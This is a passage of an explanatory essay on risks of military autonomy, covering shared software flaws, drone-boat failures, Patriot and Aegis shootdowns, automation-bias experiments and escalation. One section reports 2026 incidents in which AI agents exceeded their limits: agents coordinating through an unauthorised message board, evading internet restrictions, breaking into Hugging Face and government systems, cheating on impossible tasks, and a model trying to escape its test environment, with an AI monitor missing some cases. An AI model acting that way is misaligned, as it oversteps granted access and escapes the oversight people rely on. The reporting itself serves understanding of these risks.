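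**Spoofing** means sending a system false data. Scharre describes an experiment in which image-recognition software was more than 99.6 per cent confident that pictures resembling static or wavy lines showed animals or other objects. A person would not make that mistake, so might not think to test for it. An enemy who found a pattern that fooled one drone could paint it wherever it would be useful, and it would probably fool every other drone with the same software.

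**Jamming** can affect every weapon in an area at once. Designers must decide in advance what a weapon will do when it loses contact with its operators. If it attacks only targets that people have already approved, jamming may make it useless against anything new. If it keeps choosing its own targets, an enemy who jams the area removes human supervision from all the weapons there. An army could cut the radio link itself to keep hackers out, but Scharre thinks this would usually be a bad trade. Malware could still get in during maintenance, and the army could no longer call the weapon back.

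**Software updates** can spread a fix or a new flaw. Engineers who find an error can correct it in every copy overnight, much faster than thousands of soldiers could be retrained, so identical software is not purely a danger. But a bad update can reach every copy just as quickly, and test results for the old version may not hold for the new one. Lewis adds that a system that keeps learning in the field may change even without an update.

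Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, judge that autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, given their cost and the number that countries can produce. They define such a catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world. They are more worried about AI in and around nuclear weapons.

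### When the machines stop working

A common-cause failure can also leave machines idle. In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when boats running software by the defence company Anduril rejected their inputs and stopped in the water. Sailors worked overnight to tow them back to shore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a critical blog post, takes this account from the Wall Street Journal. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, although four sailors raised concerns in a follow-up report.

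Two months later, another drone boat stalled in a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a rival maker's boat ran into the stalled boat and jumped over its deck, The Japan Times (2025) reports. The Pentagon then paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of the boats' autonomy software, according to DroneXL (2025). L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

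Nobody reported an attack on a wrong target in these tests, so they are weak evidence for the mass friendly fire that Scharre fears. They are better evidence about the risk of depending on such systems. A boat that stops during an exercise is a nuisance, but a fleet that had planned to defend itself with thirty such boats might have nothing to replace them if they all stopped.

A force may also depend on a service outside the machines, such as a satellite network. In August 2025 a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen of the US Navy's uncrewed boats drifting off California for almost an hour. NDTV's *Starlink Outage Hitting US Drone Tests Exposes Pentagon Dependence On SpaceX* calls the network a "single point of failure", a part whose loss stops everything else. The outage was one of several disruptions of Navy tests linked to Starlink, according to Marine Link (2026), which carries the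 same Reuters report. In an April 2025 test, the network struggled with the amount of data the boats needed even though there was no outage, and a Navy report quoted in Futurism's *Hefty Payload* says reliance on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". A successful trial with a few boats may therefore be weak evidence that the same link can support a large fleet.

The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider describes a more general problem, which she calls the capability/vulnerability paradox. Digital technology makes a force more capable, so the force builds its plans around it. The more the force depends on the technology, the more an enemy gains by attacking it. The best time to attack it is at the start of a war, before the force can use it. A capability meant to deter an attack may therefore give the enemy a reason to strike first.

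The argument is strongest when many systems share one satellite network, control centre or supplier, and the force has no backup. It is weaker when the machines can work separately. If a thousand drones each carry their own guidance, an enemy cannot disable them all by destroying one target. Autonomy may even reduce a vulnerability, since last-mile guidance can keep a drone on course after jamming cuts its radio link. The drone then depends less on the radio and more on its software, which is an improvement only if the software is harder for the enemy to defeat than the radio link.

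People can also lose the ability to do the work themselves. Drivers who no longer drive get out of practice, and after some years the army may have closed their school and sold their trucks. Human drivers would then be the official backup, but the army couldn't actually use them. The ability will fade faster for some tasks than for others, and the army may not notice the loss until the machines fail.

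A civilian crash shows how hard it can be to take over suddenly from automation. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft was still flying normally, and within 11 seconds the pilots knew they had lost their airspeed readings. They still made a series of errors that stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre blames this partly on automation that the pilots found hard to understand, so the crash isn't clear proof of lost skill. It does show that a trained operator is not enough if they can't work out what the machine is doing.

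### Limiting how far a failure spreads

Armed forces can do several things about shared flaws and dependence. The hypothetical machines show roughly how much each would help.

One option is to buy several designs. Suppose the army replaces its hundred identical machines with four types, 25 of each. Each type has a different flaw, which some condition triggers on 0.5 per cent of days. The average stays at 0.5 wrongful attacks a day. A bad day now comes about once in 50 days instead of once in 200, but usually involves 25 wrongful attacks instead of 100. All four types would fail on the same day less than once in a billion days.

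That last figure depends on the flaws being independent, which may be far from true. Different makers may train their software on the same pictures or buy the same computer chips, and the Navy's boats all lost contact when Starlink failed. Buying from several makers also means the army needs more kinds of spare parts and training, and the machines may interact in ways nobody tested. The boats that collided off California came from rival companies, although the reports don't say that this contributed to the crash.

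**Staged release** means giving new software to a few machines before the rest. It works well against flaws that show up often, but much less well against the rare trigger in the example, because testers would have to wait about 600 days for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Adding more machines in the same place wouldn't shorten the wait, since the same conditions affect them all. Spreading the machines across different climates and terrain might shorten it, and so might asking skilled opponents to look for the trigger.

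The army can also **limit how many machines it uses at once and for how long**. If it launches a hundred machines in groups of ten and checks what each group hit before launching the next, a shared flaw causes ten wrongful attacks instead of a hundred. This works even if nobody knows what the flaw is, which makes it the most dependable of these measures. But a warship under attack by dozens of missiles can't wait to check the result of each shot. Time limits help too, because a weapon that can search for only five minutes has fewer chances to find a wrong target than one that can search for five hours.

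None of this lets an army do the job without the machines, which takes **practised manual operation**. In the hypothetical supply example, uncrewed trucks making 1,000 trips a month lowered total deaths from 5 to 2 a month, which saves 180 lives over five years. If an enemy then disabled all the trucks for a month, the outage would have to cause 180 more deaths than a normal month with drivers to cancel that gain. This is unlikely if another unit can lend its trucks, but quite possible if several thousand soldiers under attack have no other source of ammunition.

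If the army keeps its drivers in practice by letting them make 100 of the 1,000 trips, deaths rise from 2 to 2.3 a month, or by 18 over five years. This is justified only if the army expects the practice to save more than 18 lives in an outage. The drivers could avoid most of those 18 deaths by doing much of their training on safer roads, though they would learn less about driving under fire. The risk of a very harmful outage can therefore justify keeping some drivers in practice, even if it doesn't justify putting drivers back in every truck.

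### Does the "narrow AI" assumption still hold?

Lewis based much of his reassurance in 2018 on expecting armies to use narrow AI, which does a specific task, such as recognising vehicles in a video. He thought general AI, which would solve many kinds of problem as a human brain does, was distant, if possible at all, and quoted one researcher's estimate of 50 to 250 years. He therefore expected military systems to have no will or intent and to remain "tools rather than independent actors".

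AI companies now sell general-purpose agents, which don't fit neatly into either category. These are AI models that can take on many different tasks, choose their own steps, run computer code and use websites. They may have no will in any deep sense, and they still fall short of a human brain in some ways, but they do much more than one specific task. In 2026 several developers admitted that their agents had acted outside the limits set for them.

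In the most serious case, about 700 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test in July turned an internal system into an unauthorised message board, worked together to get around the limits on their internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person had ordered this, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, and OpenAI conceded that warning signs in the weeks before could have led it to act earlier. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened, and their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also describes a coordinated attack that lasted several days.

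Other agents had much more ordinary tasks. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that some of OpenAI's agents used unintended routes into US government websites while looking up information. One used login details it had found online to get data that was already public. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that another OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service while researching statistics. Google, Meta and Anthropic also had incidents, which they traced to tests that people had set up wrongly. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that agents also cheated because the companies had given them extremely hard or impossible tasks.

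Lewis is still right in one respect, because these incidents don't show that the agents had become conscious or chosen goals of their own. They mostly kept pursuing the goal people had given them, by means those people had not expected or allowed. But this undermines the comfort he took from calling AI a tool, because a system can do serious damage without wanting anything, and the operator who set its goal may not be able to predict how it will pursue it.

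His assumption still fits the autonomous weapons we know most about. Patriot follows fixed rules, and the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia carried a list of objects to recognise. Public evidence doesn't establish that any weapon in use chooses its targets with a general-purpose agent. But armed forces disclose little about their newest systems, so the assumption needs checking for each one. It is least safe for planning and cyber operations, where an agent would have many of the tools that agents had in these incidents.

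Several features of the 2026 cases don't carry over to weapons:

- **Means.** The agents could write code, search the internet and leave messages for one another. A small drone that can only steer towards a shape in its camera can't do any of these things.
- **Test conditions.** Some tests were meant to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, but the task was impossible without escaping. We can't use that percentage as an error rate for a weapon.
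- **Harm.** The agents broke into computers and changed websites. Nothing in these cases tells us how often an armed machine would attack the wrong person.

Scharre's point about scale does carry over. AI companies may run their models hundreds of thousands of times, so misbehaviour in a small share of runs can add up to tens of thousands of incidents, just as a tiny chance of error added up over millions of encounters in his example. He was mainly concerned with copies that fail in the same way because they share a flaw. The agents in the Hugging Face case also passed messages to one another, so a method one agent found could spread to the rest. An army that links its machines so they can cooperate should test whether bad behaviour can spread through those links.

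Using AI to check AI systems has limits too. Anthropic used an AI agent to search 141,000 records of its tests for incidents like these. The search found three but missed a set of tests in which the model also had internet access. The company found a fourth incident in that set only in August, while preparing records for outside investigators.

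## Whether human supervision catches the errors

Armed forces often answer worries about autonomous weapons by promising that a person will supervise them. Law and policy may require human judgement for other reasons, but those who support supervision as a protection against errors need to show that it works. A good test would count both the machine's errors that the supervisor stops and the correct actions that the supervisor stops by mistake.

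Scharre describes three arrangements. A person "in the loop" has to approve each action before the machine goes ahead. A person "on the loop" watches the machine and can stop it, but it carries on if the person does nothing. A person "out of the loop" can't step in before the machine has finished. Someone in the loop who approves every proposal catches no errors, even though this arrangement looks the safest.

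### What a supervisor needs

To stop an error, a supervisor needs enough time, information from outside the machine, an understanding of how the machine works, the authority to halt it and a working link to it. A person can formally approve an attack even if any one of these is missing.

Review time is the easiest factor to check. If 20 people each work 12 hours a day and together must approve 1,000 targets a day, each person has about 14 minutes per target. If faster software proposes 10,000 targets a day, each person has less than a minute and a half per target. More time doesn't always help, though. Early press reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets that Lavender suggested. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think those reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders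 accepted. If so, giving the operators longer might have changed little.

Information from outside the machine matters because an operator who rechecks the same screen may only see the same mistake. Software might label a bus as a missile launcher and show the operator a blurred picture with that label, and the operator could approve the attack in good faith. A flaw shared across a fleet could put the same false label on every operator's screen.

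Human supervision can also fail when operators don't understand the system well. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, killing ten sailors. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that the US Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. In its own review, the Navy criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on sailors who had learned on older equipment.

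Some people have the right information but not the authority to act on it. The analysts who noticed children among the vehicles in Uruzgan could only pass on a warning, which never reached the troops on the ground. A drone operator who has the authority to call off an attack may be unable to use it. For example, jamming could cut the radio link after the operator approves a target, and a bus could then pull up beside the target.

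Even a supervisor with everything on this list may stop paying attention. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece, gives the example of a radiation-therapy machine that often halted with unclear error messages. Operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. When the machine really malfunctioned, one operator restarted it several times, unknowingly giving the patient repeated overdoses.

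### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Raytheon, which makes Patriot, has described it as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

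John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. Patriot, however, operates in airspace that friendly aircraft use. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, warned in a 1992 working paper about relying on automation in air defence. But Patriot's use against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had made the Army confident, and it then reduced its crews' training and experience.

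The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what happened to the Tornado as it returned to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time:

1. The pilot began to descend. The flight path now matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have.
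2. The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. They saw a symbol on their radar display for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
3. Their equipment sent the Tornado an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. No answer came. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, and its crew didn't know. The battery could also have tried a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it.
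4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died instantly.

The Patriot crew was authorized and able to hold fire, but lacked most of the other things a supervisor needs. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay at another battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Army had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

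US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence and blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's IFF. The British inquiry listed the IFF as one of eight contributory factors, along with Patriot's criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the planning of flight routes. Both findings about the crew could be right, since the crew obeyed rules that gave them little reason to question what they saw.

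Commanders then told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing. According to Hawley, this precaution failed when radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker picked up the F-18 instead.

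An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and blamed hindsight. In his view, the Army had trusted the system naively and had never prepared its crews to oversee it. Nor did a requirement for human approval solve the problem. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track, according to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.)

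The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three main shortfalls. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system worked badly, as it had in many exercises. The air defence systems shared little information. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, not a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control.

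Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a system that is nearly always right. A general described the problem to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After 2003 the Army began teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script. His doubts are compatible with the board's advice to involve operators more if that means giving them real work during an engagement, which would probably achieve much more than telling them to watch more carefully.

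### Aegis and Iran Air Flight 655

The US Navy's Aegis system also tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire automatically, but its crews can automate each function separately. According to CSET, one setting sends IFF signals to everything within a chosen area, another assigns identities, and a third removes false tracks from the display. A crew can have Aegis point out threats for people to engage, or let it fire by itself at threats that meet set conditions. A captain could therefore automate identification and still decide whether to fire.

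Patriot also has separate settings for identification and firing. But Hawley complains that operators have few chances to influence an engagement in automatic mode, and Army guidance from 2002 made that mode the default. CSET concludes that two organisations can use the same technology differently, and that doctrine, training and certification affect how much crews defer to it. We can't rank the two services by their best-known accidents without knowing how many aircraft each system had tracked.

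The Navy's best-known Aegis accident, the USS Vincennes's shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, was in some ways the opposite of the Tornado shootdown. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement, so on this account they would have done better to trust the system.

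Ding also includes the Vincennes among his cases, but his theory is about flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. The two explanations are compatible. A computer may hold the right information while its display makes it hard to find or easy to misread, especially for people who think they are about to be attacked. A study of only the machine's accuracy would miss this kind of failure.

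### Experiments on accepting and rejecting advice

Experiments can measure how often supervisors make mistakes, at least in simple tasks. We can't calculate that rate from accidents, because investigators rarely study the many occasions when nothing happened. Researchers usually test for two opposite errors: automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is sound.

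Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten harder ones, with some of the aircraft's features hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each round. In most of these rounds, a supposed AI or human analyst then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether this advice was right or wrong.

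People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

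These percentages measure how often people changed their minds, whether or not they were right to. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so deferring to a well-tested adviser may often have been sensible. More useful evidence comes from people who had done badly in practice. When they switched to the AI's answer, those with little background in AI were right about half the time, and those with the most were right nearly 70 per cent of the time.

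Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
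| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all disagreements with the AI) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected correct AI advice (share of all disagreements with the AI) | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following a given piece of wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last three rows cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the advice when it was wrong, but no better at accepting it when it was right. Some of the disagreements involved wrong advice, so both groups must have rejected a larger share of the correct advice than the 44 or 45 per cent in the table. Some of these rejections may have come from people's confidence in their first answer rather than distrust of AI.

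The cadets' training, which includes the use of AI, may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft and so needed less help. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, though they acknowledge that they can't prove training caused it. The two surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

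The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when it had supposedly been tested extensively and 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way, while the public responded almost the same way in both cases. Responding to evidence of testing is sensible, but the supposedly better-tested adviser in this experiment was no more accurate. An army that exaggerates how well it has tested a system could therefore mislead its most careful operators.

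No lives depended on the cadets' answers, and they had no commander pressing them to hurry. The experiment also didn't test for failure to act when the machine raises no alarm, an error that matters a great deal for a person on the loop. The cadets always gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado saw Patriot's classification first. I suspect real operators who start from the machine's answer would do worse than the cadets.

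AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that in healthcare tests, even experts often failed to recognise and recover from AI mistakes. AI assistance improved results in some situations and made them worse in others. According to a research review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people are more prone to automation bias when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving a machine may therefore make its remaining errors harder for a supervisor to catch.

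### When a supervisor lowers risk

Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 2 per cent are errors. A supervisor catches half the errors but also stops 3 per cent of the correct attacks.

- Errors that get through: 20 × 0.5 = 10
- Correct attacks stopped: 980 × 0.03 = about 29

Without the supervisor, all 20 errors and all 980 correct attacks would have gone ahead. The supervisor prevented 10 of the errors but also stopped 29 correct attacks. Supervision therefore lowers total risk only if the average error does more than about 2.9 times as much harm as stopping a correct attack.

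An attack on parked military trucks will often meet this condition. If the supervisor wrongly stops it, the army may be able to try again an hour later, whereas an attack on the wrong vehicle could kill a family. Wrongly stopping a shot in missile defence can do far more harm, because there may be no second chance. Suppose each enemy missile that gets through kills ten people on average, and each mistaken shot kills the two people in a friendly aircraft. The supervisor saves 20 lives by preventing ten mistaken shots, but about 290 people die because 29 correct shots were also stopped.

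The result depends heavily on the supervisor's skill and on how often the machine is wrong. The last column of this table gives the break-even point, or how many times more harmful an error must be than a wrongly stopped action before supervision lowers risk.

| Per 1,000 proposed actions (invented figures) | Errors that get through | Correct actions stopped | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
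| Original example | 10 | 29 | 2.9 |
| Supervisor catches only 10% of errors | 18 | 29 | 14.7 |
| Supervisor wrongly stops only 0.5% | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Machine errs in only 0.2% of cases | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Machine errs in 18% of cases | 90 | 25 | 0.3 |

When a machine is very accurate, its supervisor has few errors to catch, but can still mistakenly stop at least as many correct actions as with a less accurate machine. Supervision can then add risk even if the supervisor's judgment is no worse than before. Training supervisors to make fewer wrongful stops may help as much as training them to catch more errors, but the cadets were no better than the public at avoiding wrongful stops.

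The 18 per cent in the last row comes from Patriot's record in 2003, when two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft and the other nine were against enemy missiles. Eleven engagements are too few to give a reliable rate, but so many friendly aircraft flew overhead that rare misclassifications made up a large share of Patriot's targets. A supervisor as good as the one in the example would have lowered risk unless a missile that got through did nearly four times as much harm as a mistaken shot.

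In a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, nearly all the targets would be real, and the same supervisor could do more harm than good. Although Hawley criticizes Patriot, he accepts that such an attack could overwhelm people who tried to approve each shot, and that crews can trust automation too little as well as too much.

A force could therefore require approval for each shot when many friendly aircraft are flying, and allow automatic fire when it expects a large missile attack. But switching between modes creates another opportunity for error, because everyone has to know which mode each battery is in. In 2003, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

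## More frequent use of force and escalation between states

A supervisor can stop a mistaken attack but does not decide how often a government uses the system. Leaders may use force more often when doing so does not endanger their own troops. A system that is safer per mission can therefore still raise total risk, as the hypothetical supply trucks did once their trips passed the break-even number. Unlike most supply trips, missions near a rival's forces also risk inadvertent escalation, in which a single incident may widen or intensify a conflict although neither side intended it.

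### Why leaders might use force more often

The argument has four premises:

1. Leaders hesitate to use force partly because their own people may die.
2. Uncrewed systems reduce that danger.
3. Leaders therefore approve some operations they would otherwise have rejected.
4. Those extra operations do more harm than the safer systems prevent.

Research gives mixed support to the claim that the risk of military deaths makes leaders hesitate to use force. In *Wargame of Drones*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) cites studies suggesting that such deaths reduce public support for the leaders who backed an operation, and others suggesting that the public cares more about the operation's goal and its chance of success. Deaths probably matter, but perhaps too little to support the claim when the goal is popular.

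Uncrewed systems protect the people who would have been on board, and they can save money. A crewed MC-12 reconnaissance plane costs $17 million, while a Predator drone that can do similar work costs just over $4 million.

Several studies support the premise that leaders approve more operations when they can send drones. According to Lin-Greenberg, Macdonald and Schneider found a preference for drones over crewed aircraft among US presidents, Schulman found it among national security officials, and Kreps, Walsh and Schulzke found it among the American public. But people who support sending a drone might also have supported sending a crewed plane, though somewhat less strongly, so these studies can't show how many additional operations take place.

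More than 80 countries operate military drones. Comparing how often they and other countries fight would not show whether drones make countries fight more often, because a government that expects a conflict has more reason to buy drones. It would be better to follow the same countries before and after they bought drones, alongside similar countries that bought none. Drawing on wargames, surveys and other evidence, Lin-Greenberg (2025) concludes in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make conflict more frequent, but that operations with drones are less likely to grow into wider wars. He would therefore not accept the fourth premise without a count of both effects.

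Nearly all this research is about remotely piloted aircraft. Zachary Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* extends the argument to autonomous weapons. He thinks an army made up mostly of uncrewed systems would be much more worrying than one with a few drones in support. He offers no data, and notes that cheap autonomous weapons might instead help defenders, which could discourage attacks.

The casualty argument also applies to autonomous aircraft, because they have no crew either. Autonomy could make the effect larger, since a government would not need a trained pilot for each aircraft and could fly many more missions. However, the public hostility to robots that kill, which Sparrow relies on, suggests that people may support weapons that select their own targets less than they support drones. That hostility would matter much less for an autonomous surveillance aircraft.

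### Why losing a machine provokes less retaliation

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet. This time Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Leaders tend to retaliate less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a pilot, a pattern Lin-Greenberg calls "remote-controlled restraint". They retaliate partly to prevent further attacks and partly out of anger, and both motives are weaker when only a machine is lost. A government can also keep quiet about a missing drone more easily than about a dead or captured pilot.

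Lin-Greenberg tested the idea with 28 people who had military experience, divided into seven teams of three to five. Each team played a US planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country called Katunia shot down an aircraft. He randomly assigned four teams to a scenario in which Katunia had shot down an unarmed Predator drone, and three to one in which it had shot down an MC-12 and killed its crew of four. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

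| Number of teams that... | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| proposed military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| planned a military recovery operation | 1, and only if it was easy | 2 |
| worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The drone teams chose responses such as diplomatic protests, a higher alert level or a show of force. Some members joked about losing the drone, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." But the teams worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected about how the loss would affect their country's reputation.

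With only seven teams, the result could be due to chance. If three teams would have proposed strikes whichever kind of aircraft they lost, random assignment would still have produced this exact split one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even one whose pilot had been rescued, so they apparently cared about more than deaths.

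The participants in both tests were military people, but elected leaders usually make such decisions and may worry more about public opinion. Nobody played Katunia, so the wargame measured one side's next move and not how the crisis would have ended. The result probably applies when an enemy shoots down an autonomous aircraft, but it is little evidence of what happens when an autonomous aircraft fires.

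In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders are more likely to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation. He adds that repeated losses could eventually provoke a stronger response, probably sooner if the country losing the drones has few of them.

### Two drone incidents with different endings

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth $130 million. President Trump ordered a strike on Iran and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, according to The Forge, because he worried about escalation and proportionality. The United States instead launched cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries. Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

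The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war, but according to The Forge, it also made Iran more willing to fire. Both may be right. If the aircraft had been crewed, Iran might have held its fire, or it might have fired and the American strike might have gone ahead. One incident can't show which, but the cancelled strike shows that the absence of a crew doesn't guarantee restraint.

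An incident in February 2018 ended worse. According to The Forge, an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16. Israel attacked Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus in response, until Russia stepped in to calm things down.

The Forge attributes the incident to Iran's willingness to risk a drone where it would hardly have risked a pilot. That is plausible, though nobody outside the Iranian leadership knows its reasoning. The incident also partly supports Lin-Greenberg's argument, since Israel attacked more widely after it lost a crewed jet. But his argument explains less well how the incident began, because Israel had lost nothing when it bombed the airbase in response to a drone that might have attacked Israel.

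### When machines react faster than people

Leaders in these cases had at least some time to think. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the US research institute RAND, explores what might happen with less time. In its wargame, the speed of AI and autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This works only if the other side notices, and a software change may be invisible from outside. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. For example, if a captain turns his ship away to show restraint, software on the other side may record only a new heading.

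RAND calls its report exploratory and recommends games with more scenarios. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* provides some evidence on the other side. In its crisis games, run in early 2023 and designed as a randomised trial, a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategy. Players still tried to combine several instruments of power in their response. The two findings are compatible, because CSIS tested whether people plan differently against a rival with more AI, whereas the escalation in RAND's game came from how fast the machines acted.

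Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer have warned of an extreme case, a "flash war" in which opposing autonomous weapons react to one another before people can step in. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares this with the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and turned ordinary market movements into a sudden collapse. A flash war would do more lasting harm because it would kill people, whereas the market soon recovered.

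A simple model helps explain when such an exchange would spread. Suppose each automatic attack provokes an average of *r* further automatic attacks.

- If *r* is below 1, a single mistaken shot leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) attacks, counting the first. That is 2 attacks if *r* is 0.5, and 10 if *r* is 0.9.
- If *r* is above 1, the exchange tends to grow. With *r* at 1.5, the tenth round of replies averages about 58 attacks. If each round takes two seconds, that round comes 20 seconds after the first shot.

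The value of *r* depends on how many weapons are within reach of one another and what they are allowed to fire at. A ship's gun that shoots only at incoming missiles adds little to *r*, because destroying a missile seldom causes the other side's weapons to fire. A weapon that automatically fires back at the launcher adds much more.

Real weapons run out of ammunition and need time to reach their targets, so no exchange of fire could escalate like this for long. A few minutes of fighting at a border would also become a war only if leaders chose to continue or had automated that decision too. I think this makes a flash battle considerably more plausible than a flash war. Leaders would still have to decide what to do next, with soldiers already dead and little idea of who started the fighting.

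Speed could matter most between nuclear powers. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that a country afraid of losing a conventional war quickly might turn to nuclear weapons sooner. It also says that autonomous systems might instead give leaders more time, for example if automatic defences protected a force while its leaders checked whether an attack was real.

Governments already mistake accidents for deliberate attacks. When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iranian leaders treated it as deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. Later that month, Iran nevertheless accepted a UN ceasefire resolution in its war with Iraq, so a misread accident doesn't always prolong a war. If an autonomous weapon attacked by accident, a government could truthfully say that nobody had ordered the attack, but its rival might well take this for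 an excuse.

### Language models in simulated crises

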